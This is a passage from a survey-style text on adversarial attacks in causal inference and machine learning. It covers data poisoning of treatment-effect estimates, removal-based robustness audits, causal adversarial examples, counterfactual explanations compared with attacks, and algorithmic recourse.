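With larger budgets, the fixed calculation can greatly overstate an attack's effect. In one set of simulations with a 5% budget, it gave a shift of 2.25, but the estimate moved by only 0.51 after refitting. Copies of the worst record moved it by 0.25, about half as much as a varied set of records, because the refitted models increasingly adapted to the repeated record. A check for duplicates would therefore not stop the stronger attack, which uses varied records.

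### Simulations and a study of smoking

The table gives Kim's main simulation results for a 1% budget, which is 15 records in a dataset of 1,500. The true effect is 0.5, and each figure is the median drop in the estimate after refitting. "Poor overlap" means that many people were almost certain to be treated or almost certain not to be.

| Models | Good overlap | Moderate overlap | Poor overlap |
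|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.113 | 0.413 | 1.761 |
| Outcome model wrong | 0.168 | 0.578 | 2.477 |
| Propensity model wrong | 0.097 | 0.256 | 0.736 |
| Both correct, random additions | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.001 |

With poor overlap, 15 chosen records moved the estimate by more than three times the true effect, even though both models were correct. Double robustness does not prevent this, because it only protects against one of the two models being wrong. The size of the shift depends heavily on how the records are selected, since the same number of plausible records drawn at random made almost no difference (last row).

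Kim also audited a study of 1,566 people that estimated how much weight people gain over ten years because they quit smoking. The original estimate was 3.40 kg, with a standard error of 0.44 kg. Adding 16 records lowered the estimate by 1.34 kg or raised it by 1.48 kg, more than three standard errors either way. A 5% budget was enough to lower it to about 0.04 kg.

A change in the true effect cannot explain this. For 16 new people to lower the average effect among 1,582 people by 1.34 kg, quitting would have to make each of them gain about 130 kg less than the others. It is therefore safe to assume truth proximity for the average effect among the people in this dataset, although it was doubtful for a single patient's altered record. Kim notes that honest additions can change the population a study describes, but here the estimate changes almost entirely because of the weights.

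One defence is to cap the weights. With a cap of 5, the new person in the 100-person example would lower the estimate to 0.40 instead of 0.10. In Kim's simulations with poor overlap and a 2% budget, a cap of 3 reduced the typical error after an attack from 1.37 to 0.22. It also slightly reduced the error without an attack, though Kim warns that this may not hold when the outcome model is wrong. In the smoking study, a cap of 5 helped much less, and 16 records could still move the estimate down by 1.12 kg or up by 1.21 kg.

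### The original estimate, the truth or a target

Kim reports how far the estimate moved in the smoking study. The weight caps were tested in simulations, where the true effect is known, so for them Kim reports the error against that effect. Other researchers have used "error" for either quantity.

Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, attacked estimates of how well a treatment policy would work. Off-policy evaluation uses records collected under one policy to estimate the average result of following another. For example, a hospital might assess a new rule for HIV treatment this way before using it. An average effect is a special case because it is the difference between the average results of two policies, treating everyone and treating nobody.

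Lobo and colleagues consider an attacker who slightly changes the recorded states, such as a patient's measurements. The attack calculates how sensitive the estimate is to each record, then shifts the most influential records by the largest permitted amount. In the HIV setting, corrupting 3 to 5% of the states moved the estimate by more than 340% of its original value, which they call the "error". Because the data came from simulators, they could also have estimated the policy's true value by running it, but they did not report the error against that value.

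The results varied greatly between estimators. In the HIV setting, one estimator moved by 343 to 441% and another by at most 0.1%. The caption for these figures gives the corrupted share as 1.0, which would literally mean every record, so the exact budget is unclear. The second estimator rescales its weights to add up to 1, which may limit the influence of any single record, but it still moved by 100% in a task about driving a car up a hill. Lobo and colleagues also tried a version of the fast gradient sign method, which increases the loss used to fit the models. It hardly moved the estimates, so an attack that makes the models fit worse may do little to the reported estimate.

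*Covariate Balancing Methods for Randomized Controlled Trials Are Not Adversarially Robust* (Babaei, Alemohammad and Baraniuk, 2021) considers a dishonest researcher who decides which participants get the treatment. The attack happens before there are any outcomes, so there is no original estimate to compare against. The paper instead defines error as the measured difference between the two groups minus the true average effect among the participants. Calculating the true effect requires each person's outcome both with and without treatment, so the paper uses the partly simulated IHDP data.

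Groups with matching recorded features can still differ in ways that change the measured effect, so the comparison of recorded features that trial reports often include is not enough to show that the groups are similar. Suppose four patients have identical records, two would recover with or without the drug, and the other two would not recover either way. The true effect is zero. If the researcher gives the drug only to the two who would recover anyway, the groups' records match perfectly and the measured effect is 1.

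In the IHDP data, Babaei and colleagues found treatment assignments that balanced the features well but produced errors more than six times the standard deviation of the error under random assignment. None of a million random assignments had such a large error. Larger trials did not help, because the worst-case error does not shrink as a trial grows, even though random errors do.

A real attacker would not know each subject's outcome both with and without treatment. When Babaei and colleagues had their attacker estimate the missing outcomes with a neural network, the average error fell to about 1.5 standard deviations, a fifth of the worst case. If errors are roughly normal, an untampered random assignment produces an error at least that large about 13% of the time. The practical attack is therefore much less alarming than the worst case, though a better model of the missing outcomes would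 strengthen it.

A third option is to define success by the attacker's goal. *Exploiting the Data Gap* (Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who can hide entries but cannot add or change any, perhaps because each value has a cryptographic signature. The analyst handles the gaps in a standard way, such as dropping incomplete rows or filling each gap with the average of the remaining values. The attacker chooses target regression coefficients that give one variable no influence, and learns which entries to hide so that the analyst's result comes close to the target. The attack succeeds if that variable's coefficient is no longer statistically significant.

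Hiding entries worked on all four datasets tested when the attacker knew how the analyst would handle missing values. The attacker usually had to hide between 4.5% and 18.1% of one variable's entries, but in one case had to hide 40.2%. Hiding the same share at random never worked. The coefficients measured associations, such as the one between local income and house prices in California, not treatment effects. But analysts often use a regression coefficient to estimate an average effect, so the same attack could apply there.

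These measures can disagree about a single attack. Suppose the true effect is 0.3, the original estimate is 0.5, and an attacker who wants the estimate to be zero brings it down to 0.2. The attack has caused an error of 60% by the measure that Lobo and colleagues use, but it has reduced the error from 0.2 to 0.1 by the measure that Babaei and colleagues use. The estimate is still 0.2 from the attacker's target. But if its standard error is 0.12, it is no longer statistically significant, so Koyuncu and colleagues would call the attack a success.

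### Removing records until the conclusion changes

Other researchers look for the smallest set of records whose removal would reverse a study's conclusion. This need not involve an attacker, because the records might contain mistakes, or the people in them might easily have been missing from the sample.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, introduced an approximate way to find how few records must be dropped to reverse a result. The method calculates how much each record influences the estimate, then adds up the largest influences in one direction until they are enough to reverse the result. They found that dropping less than 1% of the sample could often reverse both the sign and the significance of an estimated treatment effect, even when the original result was very precise. One example was the Oregon health insurance experiment, a large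 randomised study of Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

A precise estimate can be sensitive to dropping a small percentage of the data because its standard error shrinks as the sample grows, but the effect of dropping a fixed percentage does not. Suppose a trial has 50,000 people in each group, outcomes in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the treatment raises everyone's outcome by 0.05. The estimate will be close to 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.006, which makes it highly statistically significant. If we remove the 500 treated people with the best outcomes and the 500 untreated people with the worst, each group's average shifts by about 0.027, and the estimated effect falls just below zero. Removing the same 1% from a trial ten times as large would shift the estimate by about the same amount.

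The share of the sample that must be removed to reverse the estimate's sign depends on the size of the effect compared with the spread of outcomes. If the treatment had raised outcomes by 0.5 instead of 0.05, that share would have been about 13%.

Gabbay, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Causal Claims via Cardinality Repairs*, built a tool called Subcure that looks for the fewest removals that bring an estimate into any chosen range. Their results include:

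- **Credit risk.** Removing 42 of 1,000 records reduced the estimated effect of owning a house on a credit score from 0.13 to almost zero.
- **Developers' pay.** Removing 67 of 47,702 survey responses cut the estimated effect of higher education on annual salary from $13,236 to $8,269.
- **Disability and wages.** Removing 8,400 of about 1.2 million records raised the estimated annual advantage of not having a disability from $8,774 to $11,512.

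Standard outlier detection methods did not find these records. This agrees with Broderick and colleagues' point that a result can depend on a few records even when none of them is a gross outlier.

### Why a failed search does not show robustness

Subcure also examined 23,968 records of twins. The heavier twin's estimated risk of dying in the first year was 1.6 percentage points lower, and removing 270 records brought this difference almost to zero. But ZamInfluence, the software for Broderick and colleagues' method, achieved the same by removing 180. Both numbers are only upper bounds on the fewest removals needed, and the true minimum could be far lower than 180.

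Searches miss smaller sets because removing records together can change an estimate more than their separate effects suggest. Take a line through the origin fitted to four points, (1, 9), (2, 6), (2, 6) and (2, −5). Its slope is the sum of the products $xy$ divided by the sum of the squares $x^2$, which is 23/13, or about 1.77. Removing (1, 9) lowers the slope most, to 1.17, so a greedy search removes that point first. It then removes one of the points at (2, 6), which lowers the slope to 0.25, and needs a third removal to make the slope negative. Removing both points at (2, 6) instead gives a slope of −0.2 with only two removals.

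Greedy ranking worked for Kim's fixed models because the denominator depends only on how many records the attacker adds. In a regression, the denominator also depends on which records the analyst removes. Checking every set is impractical for realistic numbers of records. In *Finding Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig (2026) calculate that checking every set of 10 points out of 100 would take about 200 days at a million sets per second. Their fast method gives the exact answer for a single regression coefficient, but only when the analyst does not refit the models that adjust for other features. Kim's exact result has the same limitation.

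To show that a conclusion is robust, researchers need a proven lower bound on the number of records that must be removed to reverse it. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, provide one for ordinary regression. They split the effect of removing a given number of records into two parts. The first is the sum of the records' separate contributions, so sorting the records by contribution gives its largest possible value. The second comes from interactions among the removed records, and they calculate an upper limit for it. If these two bounds add up to less than the original coefficient, removing that many records cannot reverse its sign.

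In a study of whether democracies report economic growth more accurately than dictatorships, earlier methods had found 110 of the 3,895 observations whose removal reversed the conclusion. The new method gave a proven lower bound of 29, so the smallest number that reverses it is between 29 and 110. For one regression from a study of cash transfers, both bounds were 5 out of 4,543, so the smallest number is exactly five. For one of the Oregon results, the bounds were 21 and 72 out of 21,881.

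Rubinstein and Hopkins also constructed a dataset to show how badly a search can fail. In the original version, no set of 158 removals could reverse the sign of the coefficient. After they slightly changed one feature of most of the records, a very small set could reverse it. The usual search methods found only much larger sets, so an analyst who relied on them would have wrongly concluded that the changed dataset was robust.

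The same caution applies to Kim's smoking result. The 16 records that the ranking selected moved the estimate down by 1.34 kg, and a different 16 might move it further after refitting. Kim derived a guaranteed limit on this movement for refitted models with capped weights, but in the simulations the limit was typically at least 10,000 times the actual movement.

### Is a fragile conclusion a wrong one?

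In the trial with 100,000 people, the treatment helps everyone and the original estimate is almost exactly right. Removing 1% of the records reverses the estimate's sign and makes it wrong. The trial was trustworthy because coin flips decided who got the treatment, but after the removal, who remains in the data depends partly on their outcomes. Broderick and colleagues accept that sensitivity to a few records doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong, and they recommend their measure as a complement to standard errors and other checks.

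A robust conclusion can also be wrong. Suppose doctors give a useless drug to 50 patients with a mild disease, who all recover, and withhold it from 50 with a severe form, who do not. An analyst who has no record of severity will estimate an effect of 1, although the true effect is zero. Removing patients from the data cannot change that estimate as long as at least one remains in each group.

There is more reason to worry about fragility when a study will guide decisions about other people. The people who receive a new benefit never match a trial's participants exactly, and some participants drop out for reasons related to their outcomes. If a treatment appears to work only because of 1% of the sample, it may not work in a population with slightly fewer people like that 1%. Rubinstein and Hopkins say that this fragility is at least a reason to look at the data again, and may be a reason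 to doubt that the result generalises. They leave open whether a proof that a result is robust to removing data can be turned into a formal guarantee about new populations.

Another reason, given by Gabbay and colleagues, is that real datasets contain duplicates and typing errors. But most errors are not aimed at a particular result, and Kim's random additions hardly moved the estimate, while the same number of chosen records moved it a great deal. Errors seriously threaten a fragile conclusion when they are related to both treatment and outcome, for example if a clinic tends to lose the records of treated patients who die.

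Examining the influential records can help settle the matter. In the twins data, many of the 270 records seemed to come from extremely premature births, where mortality was high for both twins. A doctor would then have reason to study those births separately, but the original average would not be shown to be wrong. Fragility therefore seems to be evidence against a claim about a slightly different population, and only weak evidence against the estimate for the population studied.

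### Movement towards the truth

An attack can improve a biased estimate. Suppose hidden confounding has inflated the smoking estimate to 3.40 kg and the true effect is 2 kg. The downward and upward attacks are almost equally strong if strength is measured by how far they move the estimate, which is 1.34 kg and 1.48 kg. But the downward attack would bring the estimate to 2.06 kg and remove nearly all of the error, while the upward attack would bring it to 4.88 kg and roughly double the error, from 1.40 to 2.88 kg.

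If the original estimate is off by $E$ and an attack moves it by $M$, the new error is at least $M - E$, so the attack is certain to make the estimate worse only when $M$ is more than $2E$. In Kim's simulations with poor overlap and correct models, the typical error before an attack was about 0.07 and the median movement was 1.76, so those attacks were almost certainly harmful. In the smoking study, the downward attack is certain to do harm only if the original estimate was within 0.67 kg of the truth. The chance of that would be about 87% if the standard error captured all the uncertainty, but it does not account for hidden confounding, the extent of which is unknown.

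Gabbay and colleagues used removal as a repair in one of their tests. They calculated an effect from clean simulated data, added noisy records equal to 20% of the data, and searched for the fewest removals that would restore the original value. They wanted a large change in the estimate, and could recognise it as a repair because they already had the clean estimate.

With real data, the analyst has to supply the target, perhaps from an expert or earlier studies. Gabbay and colleagues call a large difference between the estimate and the expected effect a "causal inconsistency", and they describe the records that Subcure selects as responsible for it. That description is right only if the expected effect is right. If the expert is mistaken, deleting those records makes a good estimate worse, and the new estimate will seem to confirm the expert's belief.

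In *Causal-Privacy Audit Workflow for Synthetic and Distilled Data in Dropout Support*, Zheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared effects estimated from artificial student records with those estimated from the real records, and reported the average and largest differences. They state that these differences measure agreement with the original estimates and do not establish that the original estimates are the true effects.

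## Which altered inputs are attacks when features cause one another?

An attack on one person's record usually changes a few features and leaves the rest as they were. This is reasonable for pixels, but a person's features often depend on each other. Someone who gets a pay rise will probably save more, so a record with the new income and the old savings may not describe any real person. With a causal model of the features, we can work out which records a small change would produce. Causal knowledge can also help us judge a model when we don't know the true answer. If we know that owning pets has no influence on whether people repay loans, we can object to a model that approves a loan because of an extra pet, even if we never find out whether that person repays.

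### Neighbours that a small change could produce

A structural causal model gives each feature as a function of its direct causes and a background factor, which stands for everything the record leaves out. Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, use income $X_1$ and savings $X_2$ as an example:

$$X_1 = U_1, \qquad X_2 = X_1 + U_2$$

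$U_2$ is a personal term, such as an inheritance or a habit of thrift. Suppose someone has an income of 30 and savings of 35, in thousands of euros, so $U_2$ is 5. The usual ball around this record contains every pair of numbers within a distance $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon = 1$, it includes an income of 31 with savings of 35. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead add the perturbation to the equations, keep the background factors fixed and recompute the features. Raising income by 1 then raises savings by 1 as well, giving 31 and 36. The counterfactual neighbourhood is the set of all records that small perturbations can produce in this way:

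$$B(x) = \{\, CF(x, \Delta) : \|\Delta\| \le \epsilon \,\}$$

where $CF(x, \Delta)$ is the recomputed record.

Neither region contains the other. The record (31, 36) is in the neighbourhood but outside the ball, because its Euclidean distance from the original is 1.41. The record (30.7, 34.3) is inside the ball, at a distance of 0.99. Producing this record through the equations requires income to rise by 0.7 and the personal term to fall by 1.4. That perturbation has size 1.57, so the record is outside the neighbourhood.

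A model can look more or less robust within the neighbourhood than within the ball. If a bank's score is income plus savings, the largest change an attacker can cause is 1.41 within the ball and 2.24 within the neighbourhood. If the score is savings minus income, the figures are 1.41 and 1, because within the neighbourhood a rise in income raises savings by the same amount and the two changes cancel out.

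The right region depends on how the record changed. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues mention both real changes over time and false or mistaken entries as reasons for uncertainty about a record. Their neighbourhood suits real changes. Mistyping an income doesn't change the person's savings, so the ordinary ball describes that case better. A real rise in income may also change the true label, which calls for the error-region definition.

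### Attacking the effects of the label

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Where and How to Attack?*, include the true label in the causal model and ask which features an attacker should change. Their method is called CADE, for "counterfactual adversarial examples". They explain it with a linear model, which is easier to follow with a medical story. Let $y$ be the severity of an infection, $x_1$ the dose of virus the patient received, $x_2$ the patient's temperature and $x_3$ the heat of the room:

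$$y = x_1 + u_y, \qquad x_2 = x_3 + y + u_2$$

If all the independent terms have mean 0 and variance 1, the best linear prediction of severity is $(x_1 + x_2 - x_3)/2$. The model subtracts the heat of the room because a high temperature is weaker evidence of infection in a hot room.

Now change one feature at a time by 2 units and let the consequences follow:

- **A drug lowers the patient's temperature.** The prediction falls by 1, but the infection is as severe as before, so this is an attack.
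- **Someone cools the room.** The patient's temperature falls by 2 as well. The two changes cancel in the formula and the prediction stays the same.
- **The patient receives a smaller dose of virus.** Severity falls by 2 and so does temperature. The prediction also falls by 2, which is correct.

An ordinary attack could lower the room's recorded heat without changing the patient's temperature, which would raise the prediction by 1. This can happen if a sensor fails, but not if the room actually gets cooler. Cai and colleagues conclude that an attacker should change effects of the label, such as the patient's temperature. Changing the label's causes would also change the right answer, and changing only another cause of the same effect, such as the room's heat, does no damage.

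They describe a model that uses only $x_1$ as the most robust. In this example its mean squared error would be 1, compared with 0.5 for the full model, so a hospital that chose it for its robustness would get much worse predictions for patients who have not taken the drug.

CADE builds an attack by working out the background factors from the original record, changing the chosen feature, and recomputing whatever depends on it. For images, a generative network translates the picture into a few meaningful variables, then turns the altered variables back into a picture. One test used synthetic pictures of a pendulum, a light and the pendulum's shadow, and the classifier had to identify the pendulum's angle. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. Cai and colleagues designed the attacks in the first three columns against ResNet-50, a standard network. The last column shows random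 changes made without access to any model.

| What the attack changes | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks | A different network | Random changes, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels (projected gradient descent) | 100.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | – |
| Light angle | 75.3 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 57.7 |
| Shadow length | 98.6 | 96.3 | 98.9 | 84.2 |
| Shadow position | 95.0 | 93.9 | 94.7 | 72.2 |
| All three | 99.4 | 98.6 | 98.9 | 87.6 |

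Projected gradient descent, the repeated form of the fast gradient sign method, worked perfectly on the network it targeted but hardly at all on the others. The causal attacks worked on all of them. The comparison is uneven because projected gradient descent is limited to tiny pixel changes, while the causal attacks can make changes that are easy to see, such as a misplaced shadow.

In the light-angle row, random changes fooled the network more than half the time, even though the theory predicts little damage because the shadow moves to match the light. Cai and colleagues suggest that part of the reason is that the generative network draws imperfect pictures, which the classifier handles badly. If so, the same flaw probably accounts for some of the success in the other rows. Their synthetic test avoids this problem by using numerical measurements, and its results matched the theory. Changing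 another cause of the same effect did no damage, while changing an effect of the label did more damage when the features it causes changed too than when the other features stayed fixed.

CADE was also tested on photographs of faces, where the task was to tell whether a person was young. It succeeded in 75.8% of attacks on ResNet-50, compared with 100% for projected gradient descent. On the version trained to resist attacks, CADE succeeded in 47.0% of attacks and the best alternative in 24.1%. One altered face looked more feminine but kept its receding hairline. The original label applies less clearly to such faces than to a pendulum, because changing a face can make the person look older or younger.

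### If the causal model is wrong

Cai and colleagues think an incomplete causal graph may explain CADE's weaker result on faces, and they call obtaining the true causal process an open challenge. Observational data may not be enough to find it. Suppose income and the personal term in the savings example are independent, and both follow bell curves with variance 1. The same data would arise if savings came first, with a variance of 2, and income were half of savings plus an independent term with variance 0.5. We couldn't distinguish these models from income and savings records, however many we had. Yet raising someone's income by 1 raises their savings by 1 in the original model and leaves their savings unchanged in the reversed one.

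An analyst who picks the wrong causal model will search records that no real change could produce and miss some that could easily occur. The analyst may also mistake a cause of the label for one of its effects. Changing that feature changes the true label, so a classifier that correctly updates its prediction will seem to have been fooled. For two of their real datasets, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took causal graphs from earlier work and fitted the equations to the data, so their causal results on those datasets depend on the graphs being right.

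### An attack or an explanation?

A counterfactual explanation tells someone refused a loan what small change to their application would have got it approved. The search for such a change minimises the same kind of weighted sum as Szegedy and colleagues' search for adversarial examples:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') + \lambda \, d'(f(x'), y_{des})$$

Here $x'$ is the new record and $y_{des}$ the desired answer. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, contrast this use of "counterfactual" with the one in causal inference. A causal researcher chooses a change (the patient takes the drug) and wants to know its outcome, whereas someone explaining a model's prediction chooses the outcome (the bank approves the loan) and searches for a change that would lead the model to predict it. This search relies on correlations that the model has learned, so it may find changes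 that have no effect in the real world.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ only in what they mean to people. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disagrees. If an image classifier were right about every picture that has a right answer, nobody could fool it, so it would have no adversarial examples. But we could still explain its decisions by showing that a certain 3 would have counted as a 9 if its lines had been drawn differently.

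Freiesleben concludes that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while an explanation may be classified rightly or wrongly. A smaller difference, he adds, is that an explanation has to be the closest record with a different answer, whereas an attack only has to be close enough. An explanation that is not the closest may include unnecessary changes. For example, a woman might learn that she would have got the loan if she were a man with a higher salary, when the higher salary alone would have been enough.

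Suppose a bank's model gives one point for every €5,000 of salary and one for every pet, and approves loans for applicants with at least 10 points. In reality, people repay if they earn at least €40,000, and pets make no difference. An applicant who earns €30,000 and has one pet scores 7.

| Salary | Pets | Score | Model's decision | Would repay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €30,000 | 1 | 7 | Refuse | No |
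| €45,000 | 1 | 10 | Approve | Yes |
| €30,000 | 4 | 10 | Approve | No |
| €40,000 | 1 | 9 | Refuse | Yes |

The applicant can get the loan by earning €15,000 more or by acquiring three pets. The raise makes the approval correct, but the pets cause the model to err, so only the change in pets is an attack by Freiesleben's criterion. This holds whether the applicant lies about the pets or really buys them. In the last row, the model wrongly refuses someone who could repay. That is an error under the error-region definition, but Freiesleben doesn't count it as an adversarial example because he also requires the model's answer to differ from its answer on the original.

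An algorithm that looks for the nearest approved record will mostly find pets. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared a widely used explanation method with two well-known attacks, Carlini and Wagner's and DeepFool. For a model with a linear score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and a target score $s$, all three make the same change if their settings are chosen suitably:

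$$\delta = \frac{s - f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

With salary in thousands of euros, the bank's weights are 0.2 for salary and 1 for pets. The change given by the formula is about €580 more in salary and 2.9 more pets.

For nonlinear models, Pawelczyk and colleagues used a linear approximation near the record to derive limits on how far apart the answers can be. The limits are tighter for people close to the decision boundary. They also compared an explanation method and an attack that both use a generative network to search for realistic records. The two solve the same problem if they use the same network and may change every feature.

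The similarity held on real data about defendants and incomes. Pawelczyk and colleagues ranked the features by how much each method changed them, and the average rank correlation between an explanation and an attack of the same type was at least 0.90. For neural networks, it was between 0.63 and 0.74 when one method searched for realistic records and the other didn't. To make the comparison fair, they let the explanation methods change every feature, including ones such as age that explanations normally leave fixed, so explanations used in practice may resemble attacks less. An algorithm that never uses the right answer can produce an explanation for one person and an attack for another. These results do not refute Freiesleben, since they compare where the altered records lie and not what the right answers for them are.

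### Causal knowledge in place of a label

A bank usually can't apply Freiesleben's criterion directly, because it never learns whether a person it refused would have repaid, just as a doctor never learns whether a patient who took a drug would have recovered without it. Freiesleben acknowledges that true labels may be expensive or unknown, and suggests using a causal model instead. An adversarial example would then be a small change in causally irrelevant features that unjustly alters the predictive model's answer. He thinks partial causal knowledge may often be enough, although causal models may not suit pixels. In the loan example, it is enough to know that pets don't affect repayment. Papangelou and colleagues used the same kind of knowledge when they objected to predicted treatment effects that changed with purely prognostic features.

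The suggestion needs care when a feature is evidence for the label but does not cause it. Body temperature does not cause an infection, but a model is right to predict a worse infection when one has raised the temperature. The same fall in temperature justifies a new prediction if the patient is recovering, but leads the model to a wrong one if the patient has taken a drug to reduce the fever. So we can't sort features into relevant and irrelevant ones once and for all, because whether a change in a feature should change the prediction depends on what caused it.

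### Advice that improves the person's real situation

Recourse is advice on what someone can do to reverse an unfavourable decision. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, a change in the model's decision, from improvement, a change in the real situation. In their example, a hospital turns away visitors when a model predicts that they probably have Covid. A visitor could get in by taking cough drops to hide the symptoms, which the paper calls gaming the predictor. Getting vaccinated could also get the visitor in, and it would reduce the real risk.

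One remedy is to make the model rely less on symptoms. König and colleagues prefer to change the advice, since symptoms are highly predictive and ignoring them would cost accuracy. They look for the least costly action $a$ that gives a high enough probability of a good real outcome:

$$\gamma(a) = P(Y^{post} = 1 \mid do(a), \, x^{pre}) \ge \bar\gamma$$

Here $x^{pre}$ is the person's record before acting, $Y^{post}$ is the real outcome afterwards, and $do(a)$ means that the person carries out the action, rather than just belonging to a group of people with the same features. Only causes of the outcome are worth changing, so the method never recommends treating a symptom, such as taking cough drops for a cough.

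The individual version requires the full set of causal equations and uses everything in the person's record. The other version requires only a diagram of which features cause which, and assumes no hidden confounding. It estimates the probability for people who share the features that the action does not change, such as postcode when the action is vaccination.

König and colleagues do not require the existing model to accept the improved person. In the loan table, the applicant could repay after a raise of €10,000, but the bank's model would still refuse. If the advice had to satisfy that model, the applicant would have to earn another €5,000 for no good reason. They would rather have the bank use a predictor that recognises real improvement. If such a predictor approves scores above $t$, the probability of acceptance is at least

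$$\frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t}$$

For example, a 95% chance of improvement and a threshold of 0.5 give at least a 90% chance of acceptance.

The researchers tested the improvement-focused method on four simulated or partly simulated datasets. Wherever gaming was possible and easier than improving, ordinary explanations led to almost no improvement, and neither did an earlier kind of causal recourse, which accounts for causal links between features but still aims only at acceptance. In a simulated hiring task, both of these methods recommended that applicants polish their profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for instance by adding more commits (saved changes). The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or more experience. This advice took more effort to follow, but it held up better when the researchers fitted new models to the same data. The new models often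 rejected people who had followed the acceptance-focused advice, while results for those who had really improved changed little.

A serious objection is that improvement is itself an unobserved counterfactual. Suppose that 30% of refused applicants with a certain record would repay anyway, and 80% would repay after a budgeting course. The method gives the course a score of 0.8, which counts people who would have repaid without it. As in the 60/40 drug trial, even perfect experimental data would give only a range: between 50% and 70% of these applicants would repay because of the course.

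The objection is weaker against the score itself. The 80% is an average that a bank could check by offering the course to a random half of such applicants and lending to all of them. The individual version is harder to defend, because different sets of causal equations can fit the results of every such experiment and still predict different outcomes for the same person. König and colleagues needed simulations to know the true counterfactuals, and their experiments assume the causal knowledge is correct. They warn that a wrong causal model could make the advice much worse.

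Aiming for improvement also doesn't suit every purpose. If a model refuses someone entry because of their country of origin, they need to know why to contest the decision, and advice to get vaccinated would hide that reason.

### Why the cheapest advice is fragile

An applicant can follow a bank's advice, really improve, and still be refused. In the loan example, the bank tells the applicant with 7 points to add 3 by earning €15,000 more. If the applicant actually earned €29,500 at the start, the true score was 6.9 and the same raise brings it only to 9.9, so the bank refuses again.

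Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call an action $a$ adversarially robust if it works for every record in the region around the reported one:

$$h(CF(x', a)) = 1 \quad \text{for all } x' \in B(x)$$

They proved that the advice requiring the least effort fails this test however small the region is. If the recommended change took the applicant past the threshold, a slightly smaller change would work and take less effort. The least-effort change therefore stops exactly at the threshold, and someone who starts a little further back falls short. The proof assumes that smaller changes are always possible and always take less effort, and that the causal equations add in the background factors. It doesn't cover an all-or-nothing choice, such as whether to get a degree, which might take an applicant well past the threshold.

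If the bank told the applicant to reach €45,000 instead of naming an amount to add, a small mistake about the starting salary would no longer matter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues define advice as an amount to add because advice that fixed every feature at a target value would be immune to uncertainty by definition. Targets protect only the features they cover, so if the applicant reaches €45,000 but the pet dies in the meantime, the score is 9.

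For a linear model with linear causal equations, the remedy is to find the advice that requires the smallest change to reach a higher threshold. If the permitted changes can lower the score by at most half a point, the bank should give advice for a threshold of 10.5, which means earning €17,500 more. The amount added to the threshold depends on the causal model. For a score that adds income and savings, it is $2.24\epsilon$ with the counterfactual neighbourhood and $1.41\epsilon$ with the ordinary ball.

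In experiments on five datasets, changes of between a hundredth and a millionth of a standard deviation were enough to make the advice requiring the least effort fail. In one dataset, a hundredth of a standard deviation in age is about seven weeks. Advice for linear models was especially fragile because the search found the true minimum effort. No attack on linear models made the robust method's advice fail. For neural networks, the method worked against small changes, but some of its advice failed when the uncertainty was a tenth of a standard deviation or more.

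Robust advice takes more effort to follow, and it may not exist even if everyone has some ordinary way to get accepted. To shift some of this burden off individuals, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained models to be nearly linear around each record and to rely more on features that people can change. This made robust advice available to many more people and lowered accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. However, this training could conflict with the aim of encouraging real improvement. The number of commits on a GitHub profile is very easy to change, so relying on it more heavily would make robust advice available but also make the model easier to game.

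When an applicant follows the bank's advice and is refused again, the model may or may not be wrong. In the example, the applicant now earns €44,500 and could repay, so the second refusal is a mistake. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe a borrower who saves the amount the bank asked for and meanwhile loses some working hours. If this borrower would now default, the refusal is correct, even though the bank has broken its promise. Approving the loan anyway might harm both the borrower and the bank.

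### Explanations that a model's owner can manipulate

The attacker may also be the company that gives the advice. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, imagine a lender who wants to favour men without an auditor noticing. The auditor runs a standard explanation method on the records of refused men and women, and checks that both groups would need similar effort to get accepted. The lender trains a model to pass this check, but also to make the method give advice that takes much less effort to follow when someone adds a particular small change to a man's record before the method starts its search. In one example, the change was half a year of age.

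The trick works because common explanation methods start at the person's record and improve the answer step by step, so they can get stuck at a solution that is best only among those nearby. Slack and colleagues designed the model so that a search starting from the real record gets stuck far away, while one starting from the altered record finds a nearby solution.

On data about crime in US communities, the average cost of recourse, on a scale based on the size of the changes, was 35.7 for the protected group (mainly black communities) and 35.3 for the others. After the small alteration, the cost for the other communities fell to 1.8, a factor of about 20. The model's accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 81.2% for an unmanipulated model. With other explanation methods, and on German credit records, the alteration cut costs by a factor of 1.8 to 4.5.

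The smallest change that gets someone accepted is a property of the model, so an auditor with full access could in principle compute it and show that this advice is wrong without knowing any unobserved outcome. Slack and colleagues therefore call for explanation methods that are guaranteed to find the smallest change. Such a guarantee would expose the manipulation, but the smallest change is also the most fragile advice. An auditor might therefore want it for detecting unfairness, while a lender should recommend a larger change.

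A simpler defence is to add random noise to the record before the search. In the crime data, this limited the manipulator's cost reduction to a factor of 1.2, and the manipulated model's accuracy fell to 75%. Searching over fewer features or using a smaller model also helped.

### Advice that survives a new model

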